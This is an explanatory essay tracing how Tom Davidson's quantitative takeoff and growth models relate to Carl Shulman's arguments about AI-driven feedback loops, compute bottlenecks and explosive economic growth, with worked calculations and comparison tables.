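# Tom Davidson's models and Carl Shulman's arguments on the intelligence explosion and economic growth

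## The two bodies of work and the documented link between them

The researchers Carl Shulman and Tom Davidson study what would happen to technology and the economy if AI could do the work of human scientists and engineers. Both think progress could become far faster than anything in the historical record. Shulman has argued this mostly in conversation, and Davidson in long reports with equations and probability estimates. Both bodies of work centre on the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems improve AI, making progress much faster than it was under human researchers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good using the phrase in 1964.

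In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Dwarkesh Patel introduced Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and global health, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Shulman had earlier done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Patel said that many previous guests had traced their biggest ideas to Shulman, who keeps a low profile and had appeared on only one podcast before. Such influence is hard to document because it is rarely cited.

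Davidson's background is better documented. According to the Lawfare contributor page *Tom Davidson*, Davidson studied physics and philosophy at Oxford and has been a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy and a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Davidson's more recent papers come from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford that studies the effects of AI.

### Three feedback processes

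Shulman and Davidson both describe three processes in which the product is also one of the inputs: AI improves AI, AI raises economic output that pays for more AI, and robots build robots.

In AI research, people now design the chips and algorithms. If AI systems could do that work, better AI would do more research, which would improve AI further. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms, and each doubling of the algorithms' efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Shulman told Patel that each doubling might take 25 to 35 percent more effort than the one before. With 30 percent more work to do and twice the workforce, the next doubling takes 1.3/2, or 65 percent, as long. If the first takes eight months, the next takes about five and the one after that about three and a half. The *doubling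 time*, which is the time a quantity takes to double, keeps shrinking until the algorithms approach their limits or something else runs short.

That example is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms alone drive progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. Shulman expects software to improve faster than hardware because a better algorithm can run on every chip already in use, while a new chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. The fixed stock of chips could still hold the process back, since experiments on algorithms need computing power. A *bottleneck* is an input that limits the whole process because AI cannot quickly increase it.

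*Effective compute* puts chips and algorithms on one scale: it is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example of one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation) with 2025 software, which may be worth ten with the software of 2020. For the largest training run at a given date,

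effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

and the growth rates of the three factors add. Shulman's figures from 2023 show how fast the product can grow. He put the doubling time at about two years for hardware efficiency, about six months for training budgets and less than a year for algorithms. Even if algorithms take a full year, that comes to 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 doublings a year, an elevenfold increase. More than half of those doublings come from spending, and Shulman described the rush of money and people into AI as something that can happen only once.

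In the economic loop, AI that does paid work raises output, some of the extra output buys more AI, and the additional AI does more work, including research. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares this with most of human history, when more output supported more people and more people had more ideas. He defines *explosive growth* as growth of world output above 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

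Shulman asks how long a set of robots, computers, factories and supporting equipment would need to produce another set of equal size. Once such a system can expand without human labour, its growth could become what Davidson and Hadshar call an industrial explosion (*The Industrial Explosion*, 2025). They expect it to start later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but one that has perfected a humanoid robot would still need years to manufacture millions.

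### The order of events

Shulman's best-known account of his arguments is his conversation with Patel, published in two parts in June 2023. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's takeoff report the same month, so the report cannot be a formalization of the podcast.

Davidson's growth report came out on 25 June 2021. On 23 January 2023 he announced a draft of the second report in the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The second report is about *takeoff speed*, which is how long AI takes to go from automating a modest share of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson mostly measures from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, weighted by economic value, and the published model's median estimate is about three years. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, wrote the code and ran the simulations. It also introduced a website where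 visitors can enter their own assumptions, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In March Davidson presented the draft at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which described the event in *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

The draft had been circulating for months when the podcast appeared. In the interview, Shulman recommends the report and mentions that Epoch is hosting the model. Open Philanthropy published the report on 27 June 2023.

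Shulman gave further long interviews in 2024 to the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Davidson, at Forethought, then returned to the separate loops. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) covers the software loop, and Davidson's paper with Hadshar on robots followed in May. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* divides AI progress more finely, into software, chip technology and chip production. It gives them roughly 50, 65 and 80 percent chances, respectively, of being able to sustain accelerating progress on their own.

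Those percentages rested on mathematics that Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden had not yet published. Both later wrote a working paper with Davidson and the economist Anton Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which combines the research loop and the economic loop in a single model. In that paper, "explosive" growth means growth whose rate keeps rising, with no threshold at 30 percent, so its claims about explosive growth are not directly comparable with those from 2021.

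### What Davidson and Shulman say about the debt

In the takeoff report's acknowledgements, Davidson first thanks Shulman, "especially for introducing many of the core ideas", then the Epoch team, and then 27 people who gave feedback. Shulman told Patel that the report "spun out of work I had done previously", that he had advised on it, and that Davidson had "really carried it forward". The two accounts agree, and there seems little reason to doubt either.

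Neither says which ideas these were, but one candidate appears in the interview. Shulman describes a method he calls input-output curves, which compares how many times a technology's performance doubled with how many times the research effort behind it had to double. About ten years earlier, at MIRI, he had done an early version of this for computer chips, using data mainly from Intel and other large manufacturers. That would date the analysis to around 2013, eight years before Davidson's first growth report. The takeoff model needs the same relationship, for algorithms as well as chips, to calculate how much progress a given amount of research produces.

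This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Davidson got the relationship from Shulman. Economists had been measuring it too. Shulman relies on one of their papers, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and Davidson takes his equations for research progress from growth economics. Davidson also says that the takeoff report's compute-centric approach was inspired by Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy forecast by Ajeya Cotra of when transformative AI might arrive. In this approach, AI capabilities rise continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. Shulman probably passed on a way of thinking about the feedback, which Davidson combined with Cotra's framework and standard growth models.

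Shulman's documented role in the 2021 growth report was smaller. Davidson thanks Holden Karnofsky, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, for prompting the investigation and Cotra for guidance throughout, and lists Shulman as one of six people who reviewed drafts in depth. Shulman therefore knew Davidson's work on growth well before the takeoff report, and the two could have influenced each other. When Patel asked for a historical analogy to AI improving itself, Shulman chose the long-run growth of human population and technology, which Davidson's report had examined.

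The robot paper neither cites nor thanks Shulman in its main text, and the note on authorship says only that "Tom did the original thinking" and that Hadshar did later thinking and the writing. Yet the argument closely resembles what Shulman had told Patel two years before. In both accounts, AI first directs human workers through phones or similar devices, raising their productivity towards that of the best workers. Office workers move into manual jobs, and robots gradually take over the physical work. In both, bacteria and then fruit flies serve as comparisons for how fast machines might eventually reproduce. *The industrial explosion*, the forum version of the paper, nevertheless says that the subject has had "remarkably little attention".

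The resemblance has several possible explanations. Davidson may have absorbed the argument over years of discussion with Shulman and no longer associated it with a particular source. Both may have learned it from others, since the idea of self-replicating machines is much older than either of them and both refer to Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology. Or they may have thought of the same examples independently because both were asking how fast a robot economy could grow. Given their earlier collaboration, wholly independent invention seems the least likely explanation, but the documents don't establish which one is correct.

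### How other writers cite them

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. In the technical write-up behind that article, Binder cites Shulman together with Davidson and Hadshar for the radical view of AI-driven growth, in contrast to economists who expect a few percentage points at best. Binder's list of earlier estimates that agree with the one-year figure includes Davidson and Hadshar but not Shulman.

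Shulman had given Patel a robot doubling time of less than a year, later falling to months. His figure allows for technical improvements and large cost savings, while Binder holds technology fixed, as Davidson and Hadshar do for their starting estimate. This difference may be why Binder left Shulman's figure off the list. Another possible reason is that a paper with an appendix is easier to cite for a number than a remark two hours into a podcast.

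Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, thank Davidson and Shulman for feedback on their review of the arguments. They follow the definition of explosive growth in Davidson's 2021 report and credit the report with the point that AI could bring back accelerating growth even though new ideas are getting harder to find.

Other texts mention Davidson but not Shulman. CSET quotes Good on machines that improve themselves, then gives Davidson as an example of a more recent thinker on the subject. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes Davidson's model as the most complete its author has seen of how the software loop might start and then run out. These few cases are consistent with writers citing Shulman for the general picture and Davidson for a model or a figure. But only Binder makes that distinction within a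 single text, so there is too little evidence to call it a pattern.

The works that cite both men also come from a small circle. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Davidson wrote both reports and which Shulman advised. Davidson also commented on Binder's calculations. Open Philanthropy supported the review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had given feedback on the takeoff report. Shulman cited Besiroglu's research and Epoch's data when he explained the software loop to Patel. Because these researchers have read one another's drafts for years, any agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

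## When AI research speeds up AI research

### How much harder each improvement is

Shulman told Patel that over the period *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* examines, the computing power a dollar buys rose a million-fold, while the research effort behind computer chips rose 18-fold. He argues that if the chips themselves could do the research, the million-fold increase in computing power would cover the 18-fold increase in work many times over. This is his reply to people who read the 18-fold rise as a sign that progress will stall.

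A million-fold rise in computing is about 19.9 doublings, and an 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.2, so computing doubled about 4.8 times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is the *returns to research*, or r. Strictly, r counts all the research done so far and not the current workforce, but the ratio is the same if research effort grows at a steady rate. Its inverse, β, measures *diminishing returns*. Each doubling of a technology multiplies the effort needed for the next one by 2 to the power β. For chips β is about 0.2, so each doubling takes about 16 percent more work than the one before. Davidson and his co-authors also use 0.2 in their 2026 paper, but they take it from the same study, so their agreement with Shulman on hardware adds no independent evidence. Eth and Davidson had earlier reported slightly higher values of r, about 7 for hardware historically and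 about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. They warn that both may be too high, because factories also improved through practice and scale.

The two men differ on software. Shulman's guess that each doubling takes 25 to 35 percent more effort than the last implies a β of 0.32 to 0.43 and an r of 2.3 to 3.1. He also told Patel that the number of people driving software advances takes several years to double while algorithmic efficiency doubles in less than a year, which fits his guess. The 2026 paper uses a β of about 1, so each doubling takes twice the effort of the last.

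If AI does all the research and labour is the only input, as in the earlier example, each doubling takes 2^β/2 times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if it is above 1. The table starts each case from Shulman's eight-month doubling time. It includes Davidson's 2025 central estimate and range, which come from his work with Houlden. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) summarizes them.

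| Estimate for software | r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings (months) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 30% harder each time | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 8, 5.2, 3.4 | 23 months |
| Davidson 2025, central | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 8, 7.1, 6.3 | 73 months |
| Davidson 2025, high | 3.6 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 8, 4.8, 2.9 | 20 months |
| Davidson 2025, low | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 8, 23, 64 | no limit |
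| 2026 paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8, 8, 8 | no limit |

The last column sums an infinite series to give the total time that an unlimited number of doublings would take. That total is 23 months on Shulman's figure and six years on Davidson's central figure. In both cases, this only means that something outside the calculation has to stop the process.

Human researchers take roughly eight months per doubling, and a large AI workforce would start faster. Eth and Davidson use one month per doubling for illustration, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. At that pace, progress could be very fast even without acceleration. With a β of exactly 1, twelve doublings a year would multiply AI's research capacity about 4,000-fold.

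Much of the gap between Shulman's and Davidson's estimates of r seems to come from an adjustment for the growing supply of chips in the historical data. Eth and Davidson collect estimates of r from several fields: 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They raise these to allow for improvements not included in the efficiency data, such as better fine-tuning, and arrive at 1 to 4. Shulman's range falls within that one. They then cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers in the historical data had more chips to experiment with every year, and AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would not. Shulman also told Patel that more computing power allows more experiments, so its effects can be mistaken for those of better software, but he gave no separate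 figure for a fixed stock.

The data can't show whether the cut is the right size. The image-recognition estimate, for example, measures research effort by counting the people who published papers. Earlier estimates gave a substantial probability that r is above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but the forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says they rest on weak data and misspecified models. It describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments.

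### The 2023 takeoff model

In the calculation above, AI does all the research. Davidson's takeoff model covers the years before that, when people and AI share the work. It divides takeoff into a distance and a speed.

The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from ten to a hundred million plausible. A task counts only if AI could "readily" automate it, meaning that businesses would profit from switching and could do so within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the AI. In an example from the fuller *Takeoff speeds report*, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated the task only once it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day.

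The speed comes from a simulation. At each step, spending, chip quality and software quality determine the size of the largest training run. That size determines which tasks AI can do, and the chips in use determine how many copies can do them. Those copies contribute to chip and software research and to economic output, which pays for a larger training run at the next step.

Davidson built his estimate in stages, which show what each part contributes. A simple calculation with human investment alone gives an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. The full model has more bottlenecks and gives about 12 years without help from AI. Letting AI automate research and other work cuts this to about five. Epoch AI then ran the model on 10,000 sets of assumptions and got a median of 2.9 years. Part of the drop from five years comes from runs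 in which AI that can do everything needs relatively little compute, so the distance from the 20 percent mark must also be short, which has little to do with feedback. The rest reflects the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

The middle 80 percent of runs range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. For tasks in AI research alone, the median is 4.3 years, because in many runs AI reaches 20 percent of those tasks well before it reaches 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy. Davidson's own central estimates are similar, at three and five years, but have a wider spread to allow for delays and sudden breakthroughs that the model leaves out. The model has no separate input for data, for instance, and ignores the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it.

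Davidson expects the step from AI that matches human professionals to AI that far surpasses them to take less than a year. An account of his report on the blog Astral Codex Ten includes a calculation that shows why. Suppose that by the time AI matches professionals, doubling software quality takes 4 million researcher-years, 100 times what it took at the time of writing. A company that spent four months training the AI could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the chips used for training. Those copies would double software quality in two weeks, rounded up to a month in the example.

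The blog also reports attempts to remove the explosion by changing the model's settings. Most changes moved its date without altering its shape. The explosion disappeared if extra researchers working in parallel added very little, or if the tasks AI could not do held everything else back. The model's "conservative" preset also removed it, even with those two settings at their normal values. The explosion therefore depends on more than one assumption, and the model's structure doesn't guarantee it.

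### When the acceleration begins

Shulman told Patel that AI that fully matches humans comes "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", which has to start with weaker AI. He looks for the point when AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 to 100 percent. At 100 percent, the doubling time for software falls from eight months to four, and the next generation of AI might then add 200 percent. By the time AI can do everything a human can, he expects the doubling time to be four months, then two, "going into one month".

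AI could reach that threshold despite serious weaknesses, because it is cheap enough to use in ways that would be absurd with people. Shulman's examples include asking a model the same question many times and taking a majority vote, and having it write huge numbers of programming problems, with automatic tests, to train its successor.

Davidson's model has the same logic, as a simplified version shows. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of research tasks in unlimited quantity, and people spread themselves evenly over the rest. The gain depends on how much the remaining tasks limit total output, which economists describe with a parameter ρ. At zero there is no hard limit, and the limit tightens as ρ falls further below zero. Astral Codex Ten reports a value of −0.5 from Davidson's model, which means research output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f)³. Automating 13 percent of tasks then adds about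 50 percent to output, and automating 20 percent nearly doubles it. These are upper bounds, since the number of AI copies is finite and experiments need chips.

On these assumptions, Davidson's starting point of 20 percent is at about the top of Shulman's threshold. It may even come later, because Davidson's main measure counts tasks across the whole economy and he expects AI research to be automated sooner. Shulman's early acceleration and Davidson's three-year takeoff therefore appear to cover much the same period. Shulman adds that stronger bottlenecks would delay more of the scientific and economic gains until AI can do the last few tasks.

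### How likely, how fast and how far

In 2025 Davidson asked what would happen after full automation if the supply of chips stopped growing. Patel had asked Shulman nearly the same question, whether software alone could produce an explosion if hardware progress stopped. Shulman answered for a case where chip designs stop improving but factories keep making more chips at lower cost. He gave no probability for the case where the number of chips is fixed.

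Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent if people don't act to prevent it. They were reluctant to give the range, and put it in a footnote, because they didn't want readers to anchor on it. They call the alternative a "fizzle", in which r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, AI capacity would still grow about 30-fold in the first year. They roughly estimate that this is comparable to today's pace, which includes gains from growing hardware.

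In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guessed that there was about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress. These outcomes are less dramatic than those Shulman's 30 percent figure would imply if nothing else slowed progress.

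Davidson claims more room for software improvement than Shulman does. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, which they equate with four more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Shulman told Patel that he would not assume human brains were far from the most efficient software possible. In his account, AI becomes "wildly super intelligent" mainly through advantages that people lack, such as far longer training, faster thinking and the ability to copy itself. His argument requires much less room for software improvement than Davidson and colleagues estimate.

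### Software first, then chips

Davidson, like Shulman, expects software progress to speed up first, and he and his colleagues estimate the delays involved. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing one is much quicker. The first chips of a new design can be made within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes far longer. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, which suggests that making as many chips as already exist would take about 12 months. Building new chip factories takes years.

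They also expect AI companies to automate their own research before anyone automates chip design. The companies control their own workflows and can generate the data needed to train AI on them. Chipmaking happens at other firms, where much of the skill passes from master to apprentice and testing a new process requires physical experiments. They expect chip production to be automated last because it also needs capable robots. The later loops could still sustain acceleration if the first one doesn't. Davidson and colleagues give software and chip technology together about a 75 percent chance of sustaining it, and all three loops about 90 percent.

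Not all software improvements take effect immediately. If every generation of AI took the full three months to train, the doubling times in the table could not keep shrinking. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Improvement would be slower, though, because the part of the gain used to shorten training could not also go into a larger model. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time from automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

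### Do experiments need more chips?

A fixed stock of chips may impose a harder limit. Machine learning researchers find out what works mostly by running experiments, and a million extra researchers would achieve little if they were all waiting for the same computers. Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion and answers it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

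He states the objection with a standard formula from economics, using the parameter ρ from above:

pace of progress = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, the researchers' term shrinks towards zero as their number grows. With chips fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which caps progress at about six times its present speed, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. The cap is 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1, and there is no cap at zero. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow again after approaching its cap.

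Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varies by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data also cover adding workers, not making them smarter or faster. He finds the implied caps hard to believe too, because unlimited brilliant researchers could surely achieve more than a sixfold speed-up by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping the failures early. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments.

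This last reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, efficiency gains go into making models bigger, and the number of useful experiments does not rise. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer of these near-frontier experiments. That is a good reason to doubt a strict limit, but it is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power and the number of researchers both grew enormously in that decade.

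Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship directly. They collected data on research computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula. Chips and researchers can replace each other in the version that counts all research computing, but they are complements in the version that adjusts for the growing size of frontier models, so a fixed stock of chips would hold progress back. The result depends on the same assumption that Davidson and his critics disagree about, and four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the two versions.

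Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion start but might stop it after several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. This doesn't conflict with the 30 to 60 percent he and Eth gave the acceleration, which is a much less demanding event. His range for ρ is well above the −0.5 of the 2023 model. If −0.5 were applied to chips and researchers in the formula above, it would cap progress at four times its present speed. The 2023 model could still produce a fast takeoff with that value, partly because its supply of chips kept growing.

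Shulman had told Patel that the doublings speed up only if computing power can replace the other inputs that research needs, because any necessary input it can't replace eventually becomes a bottleneck. He noted that AI companies had begun to spend far more on computing relative to salaries. When Patel objected that testing ideas on large models costs millions of dollars, Shulman agreed and suggested that AI would learn from small networks and short problems instead. Davidson later relied on much the same workaround, so both forecasts are weaker if small experiments turn out to be poor guides.

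### AI's share of research in 2026

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Infobae reported in October, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, that the company's daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

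Neither figure measures productivity, which Shulman's threshold refers to. If Claude had taken over 26 percent of a fixed amount of work and the staff had used the freed time equally well, output would have risen by about 35 percent, short of his 50 percent. In the simplified task model above, with unlimited AI labour, automating 26 percent of tasks would raise output by about 150 percent, well past his 100 percent. The true effect could also be smaller than either, since people still supervised the work and Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models to decide who had led it. Lines of code are an even poorer guide, because engineers can produce 45 times as much code without making 45 times as many discoveries, particularly if they are waiting for chips to run their experiments.

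The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months shows how quickly AI can move into this kind of work. To tell whether Anthropic has crossed Shulman's threshold, one would need to know how much faster its algorithms are improving than they would without Claude, given the same staff and chips.

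## From faster research to faster economic growth

Better algorithms and chips do little for economic growth while people still do most of the work. A standard formula from growth economics shows why:

output = technology × machines^α × workers^(1−α)

Here "machines" stands for all equipment and buildings, α is the share of income that goes to their owners, and 1−α is labour's share. If labour's share is 0.6, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by a factor of 2^0.4, or 32 percent. Reinvesting the gain gives 32 percent more machines, which add only another 12 percent to output, and each further round adds less. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling them would double output, which would pay for doubling them again. Any improvement in technology would then make the next doubling faster.

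In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of his growth report for general readers, Davidson (2021) uses laptops as an example. The first billion laptops, given to the workers who would benefit most, would raise output. After ten billion, another billion would do little, because there would be too few people to use them. That limit would not apply if one could also build AI systems that do anything a person could do with a laptop.

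Before modern times, extra output supported more workers, whose new ideas raised output further. In Davidson's illustration, every hundred new ideas let the population double. The first hundred take 3,000 years, the next hundred take 1,000, and the hundred after that take 300, because each time there are more people to think of them. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, so rising output no longer produced more people to have ideas. Since 1900, the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year. Using extra output to buy more AI systems would restore the feedback loop, because those systems could also come up with ideas.

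The historical part of this argument is the weaker one. Estimates of ancient output are rough, and many economists explain the acceleration by a single change around the industrial revolution, such as a shift to production that needed less land. That explanation gives less reason to expect AI to raise growth again. Davidson cites one test that favours the ideas loop. The economist Michael Kremer compared five isolated regions and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The rankings would match by chance once in 120 times, so the result is suggestive, but five regions is a tiny sample. The argument from modern growth models doesn't depend on ancient data and requires only that machines can replace workers.

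Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century, meaning more than 30 percent a year, at 10 percent or more. He reached this figure by combining a chance of over 30 percent that human-level AI arrives early enough with a chance of over a third that it then causes explosive growth. He also thought there was at least a 25 percent chance that the economy would be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100. In a survey he consulted, the experts all thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, though the survey had not prompted them to consider advanced AI. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that his 30 percent estimate for the arrival of human-level AI looks very cautious. Economists still dispute his one-in-three estimate that such AI would cause explosive growth.

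### Wages and the price of chips

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), Shulman told Rob Wiblin that an H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost about $30,000 and had computing power close to that of a human brain, though less memory. Millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour. If software were good enough to do their work, then at $100 an hour the chip would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of running day and night. Electricity would add little to the cost, since a computer as energy-efficient as the brain would draw 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour.

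Shulman accepts that chips would cost more if the industry tried to expand very fast. TSMC, the leading chipmaker, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion, which it normally uses for years. To recover that $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to raise its prices about 2.4-fold. Even if the whole price of an H100 rose 2.4-fold, a month of work done on the chip would pay for it.

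These payback times show how strong the incentive to build chips would be, but they are not growth rates for the economy, because the $100 wage would not last. Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time to fall by a factor of tens of thousands or more relative to the price of a piece of toast.

The lasting effect would come from the quantity of AI labour. Shulman calculates that capturing 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth would supply about a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 AI workers that each use as much power as a human brain. At $100 an hour around the clock, their work would be worth about $44 billion a year per person, which he rounds up to more than $50 billion. This figure values a physical upper limit at today's wages, so it is not a forecast of GDP.

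For growth, the size of the research workforce matters more. Shulman expects it to grow from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to the equivalent of billions and then trillions, and he would be surprised if so large an increase didn't affect the growth rate. He thought it more likely than not that such a transition would clearly begin within 20 years. He says that most economists disagree sharply, and that some suggest a billion times as many scientists might raise growth from 4 percent to 6 percent.

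### Wiblin's objections

Wiblin asked why growth has been flat or falling for 50 years if such a change is near. Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a small portion of the economy's tasks. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as human clerks once did, but the rest of the economy didn't keep pace, so the extra arithmetic was worth less and less. Each doubling of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15 percent. The supply of computing was also small compared with that of human brains. Ten million H100s a year would add only about 0.1 percent to the computing done by 8 billion brains.

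This explains the flat record, but the record would look the same if AI were never going to matter much. The one-fifth figure is a better test. Shulman expects it to rise to one or more as AI learns to do more kinds of work, and the rise should show up in the industry's revenue before it shows up in GDP.

A second worry is that greater intelligence may bring smaller and smaller benefits. Shulman grants this for some problems. For example, even an economy a trillion times larger might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so. But his argument depends only on having very large numbers of AIs that match the best human workers. Japan's economy can be much larger than Singapore's simply because Japan has many more people doing similar work. He adds that far more training than any human could get might plausibly be worth 4 to 16 times the wages of a typical graduate-degree holder.

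Extra copies may help less in research than in production. A second factory can make as much as the first, but copies doing research may get in one another's way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that more researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. The article describes this as implausible for the number of researchers AI would allow, and concludes that the usual evidence for an explosion is weaker than it seems, though an explosion remains probable. Shulman's reply is vulnerable to this problem because it relies on having many AI researchers. AI that thinks faster than people would ease the limit, but human-level copies would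 then no longer be enough for the argument.

Wiblin also doubted that an economy could double within months. Bacteria can double in less than a day, but larger and more complex organisms take longer, and an industrial economy is very complex. Shulman accepts the pattern but attributes much of it to food and learning. Wild animals use most of the energy they get from food to find more, whereas farm chickens with unlimited feed grow larger than wild adults in six weeks. People also need years to learn adult skills, but developers can copy a trained AI in full. These replies address two causes of slow growth in animals, but they don't establish how fast factories could reproduce.

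### AI can advance faster than GDP

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model predicts a smaller immediate gain. If physical capital and technology stay fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. The bottleneck formula used earlier for chips and researchers gives the same figure if ρ is −0.5 and cognitive labour has half the weight. This gain is large, equal to just over five years of growth at 30 percent a year, but further growth has to come from building more equipment or inventing better technology.

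AI capability can therefore grow faster than GDP. A company could have AI able to do every office job while national statistics still showed fairly ordinary growth. The model's three-year median for takeoff is based on which tasks AI can do, not on GDP.

Shulman also expects capability gains to come before faster economic growth. He told 80,000 Hours that while computing power is scarce, it will go to the best-paid work, such as AI research, engineering and management. AI would take over jobs paying ten dollars an hour last.

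Governments could widen the gap by restricting construction or the use of AI. Shulman doubts they would hold growth back for long. A single country that allowed robot factories could become far richer than its neighbours, and the others would fear falling behind militarily. He contrasts this with nuclear power, which countries could give up without losing much. Still, he has "reasonable hope" that the great powers would avoid the maximum speed, and suggests that even an enthusiast for growth might accept an economy that doubles every year instead of every month.

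### When growth keeps accelerating

In their 2026 working paper, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson and colleagues combine the research loop and the economic loop in one condition. Growth keeps accelerating if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in chip research and f_A in all other research. Each β measures how quickly the corresponding kind of research gets harder.

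To see why these terms add up, suppose the total amount of AI labour doubles. If AI does a share f_S of software research, research effort rises by f_S of a doubling and software improves by f_S/β_S of a doubling. Chips likewise improve by f_H/β_H of a doubling. Automated production raises output by f_Y of a doubling, once investment in other equipment has caught up. General research improves technology by f_A/β_A of a doubling, and reinvestment multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α). The extra output from both buys more chips. Better software, better chips and more chips all increase AI labour. If these increases total more than one doubling, each round produces a bigger increase than the last.

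The table uses a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research, with a labour share of 0.6. With a β of 3.1, each doubling of general technology takes almost nine times as much effort as the one before.

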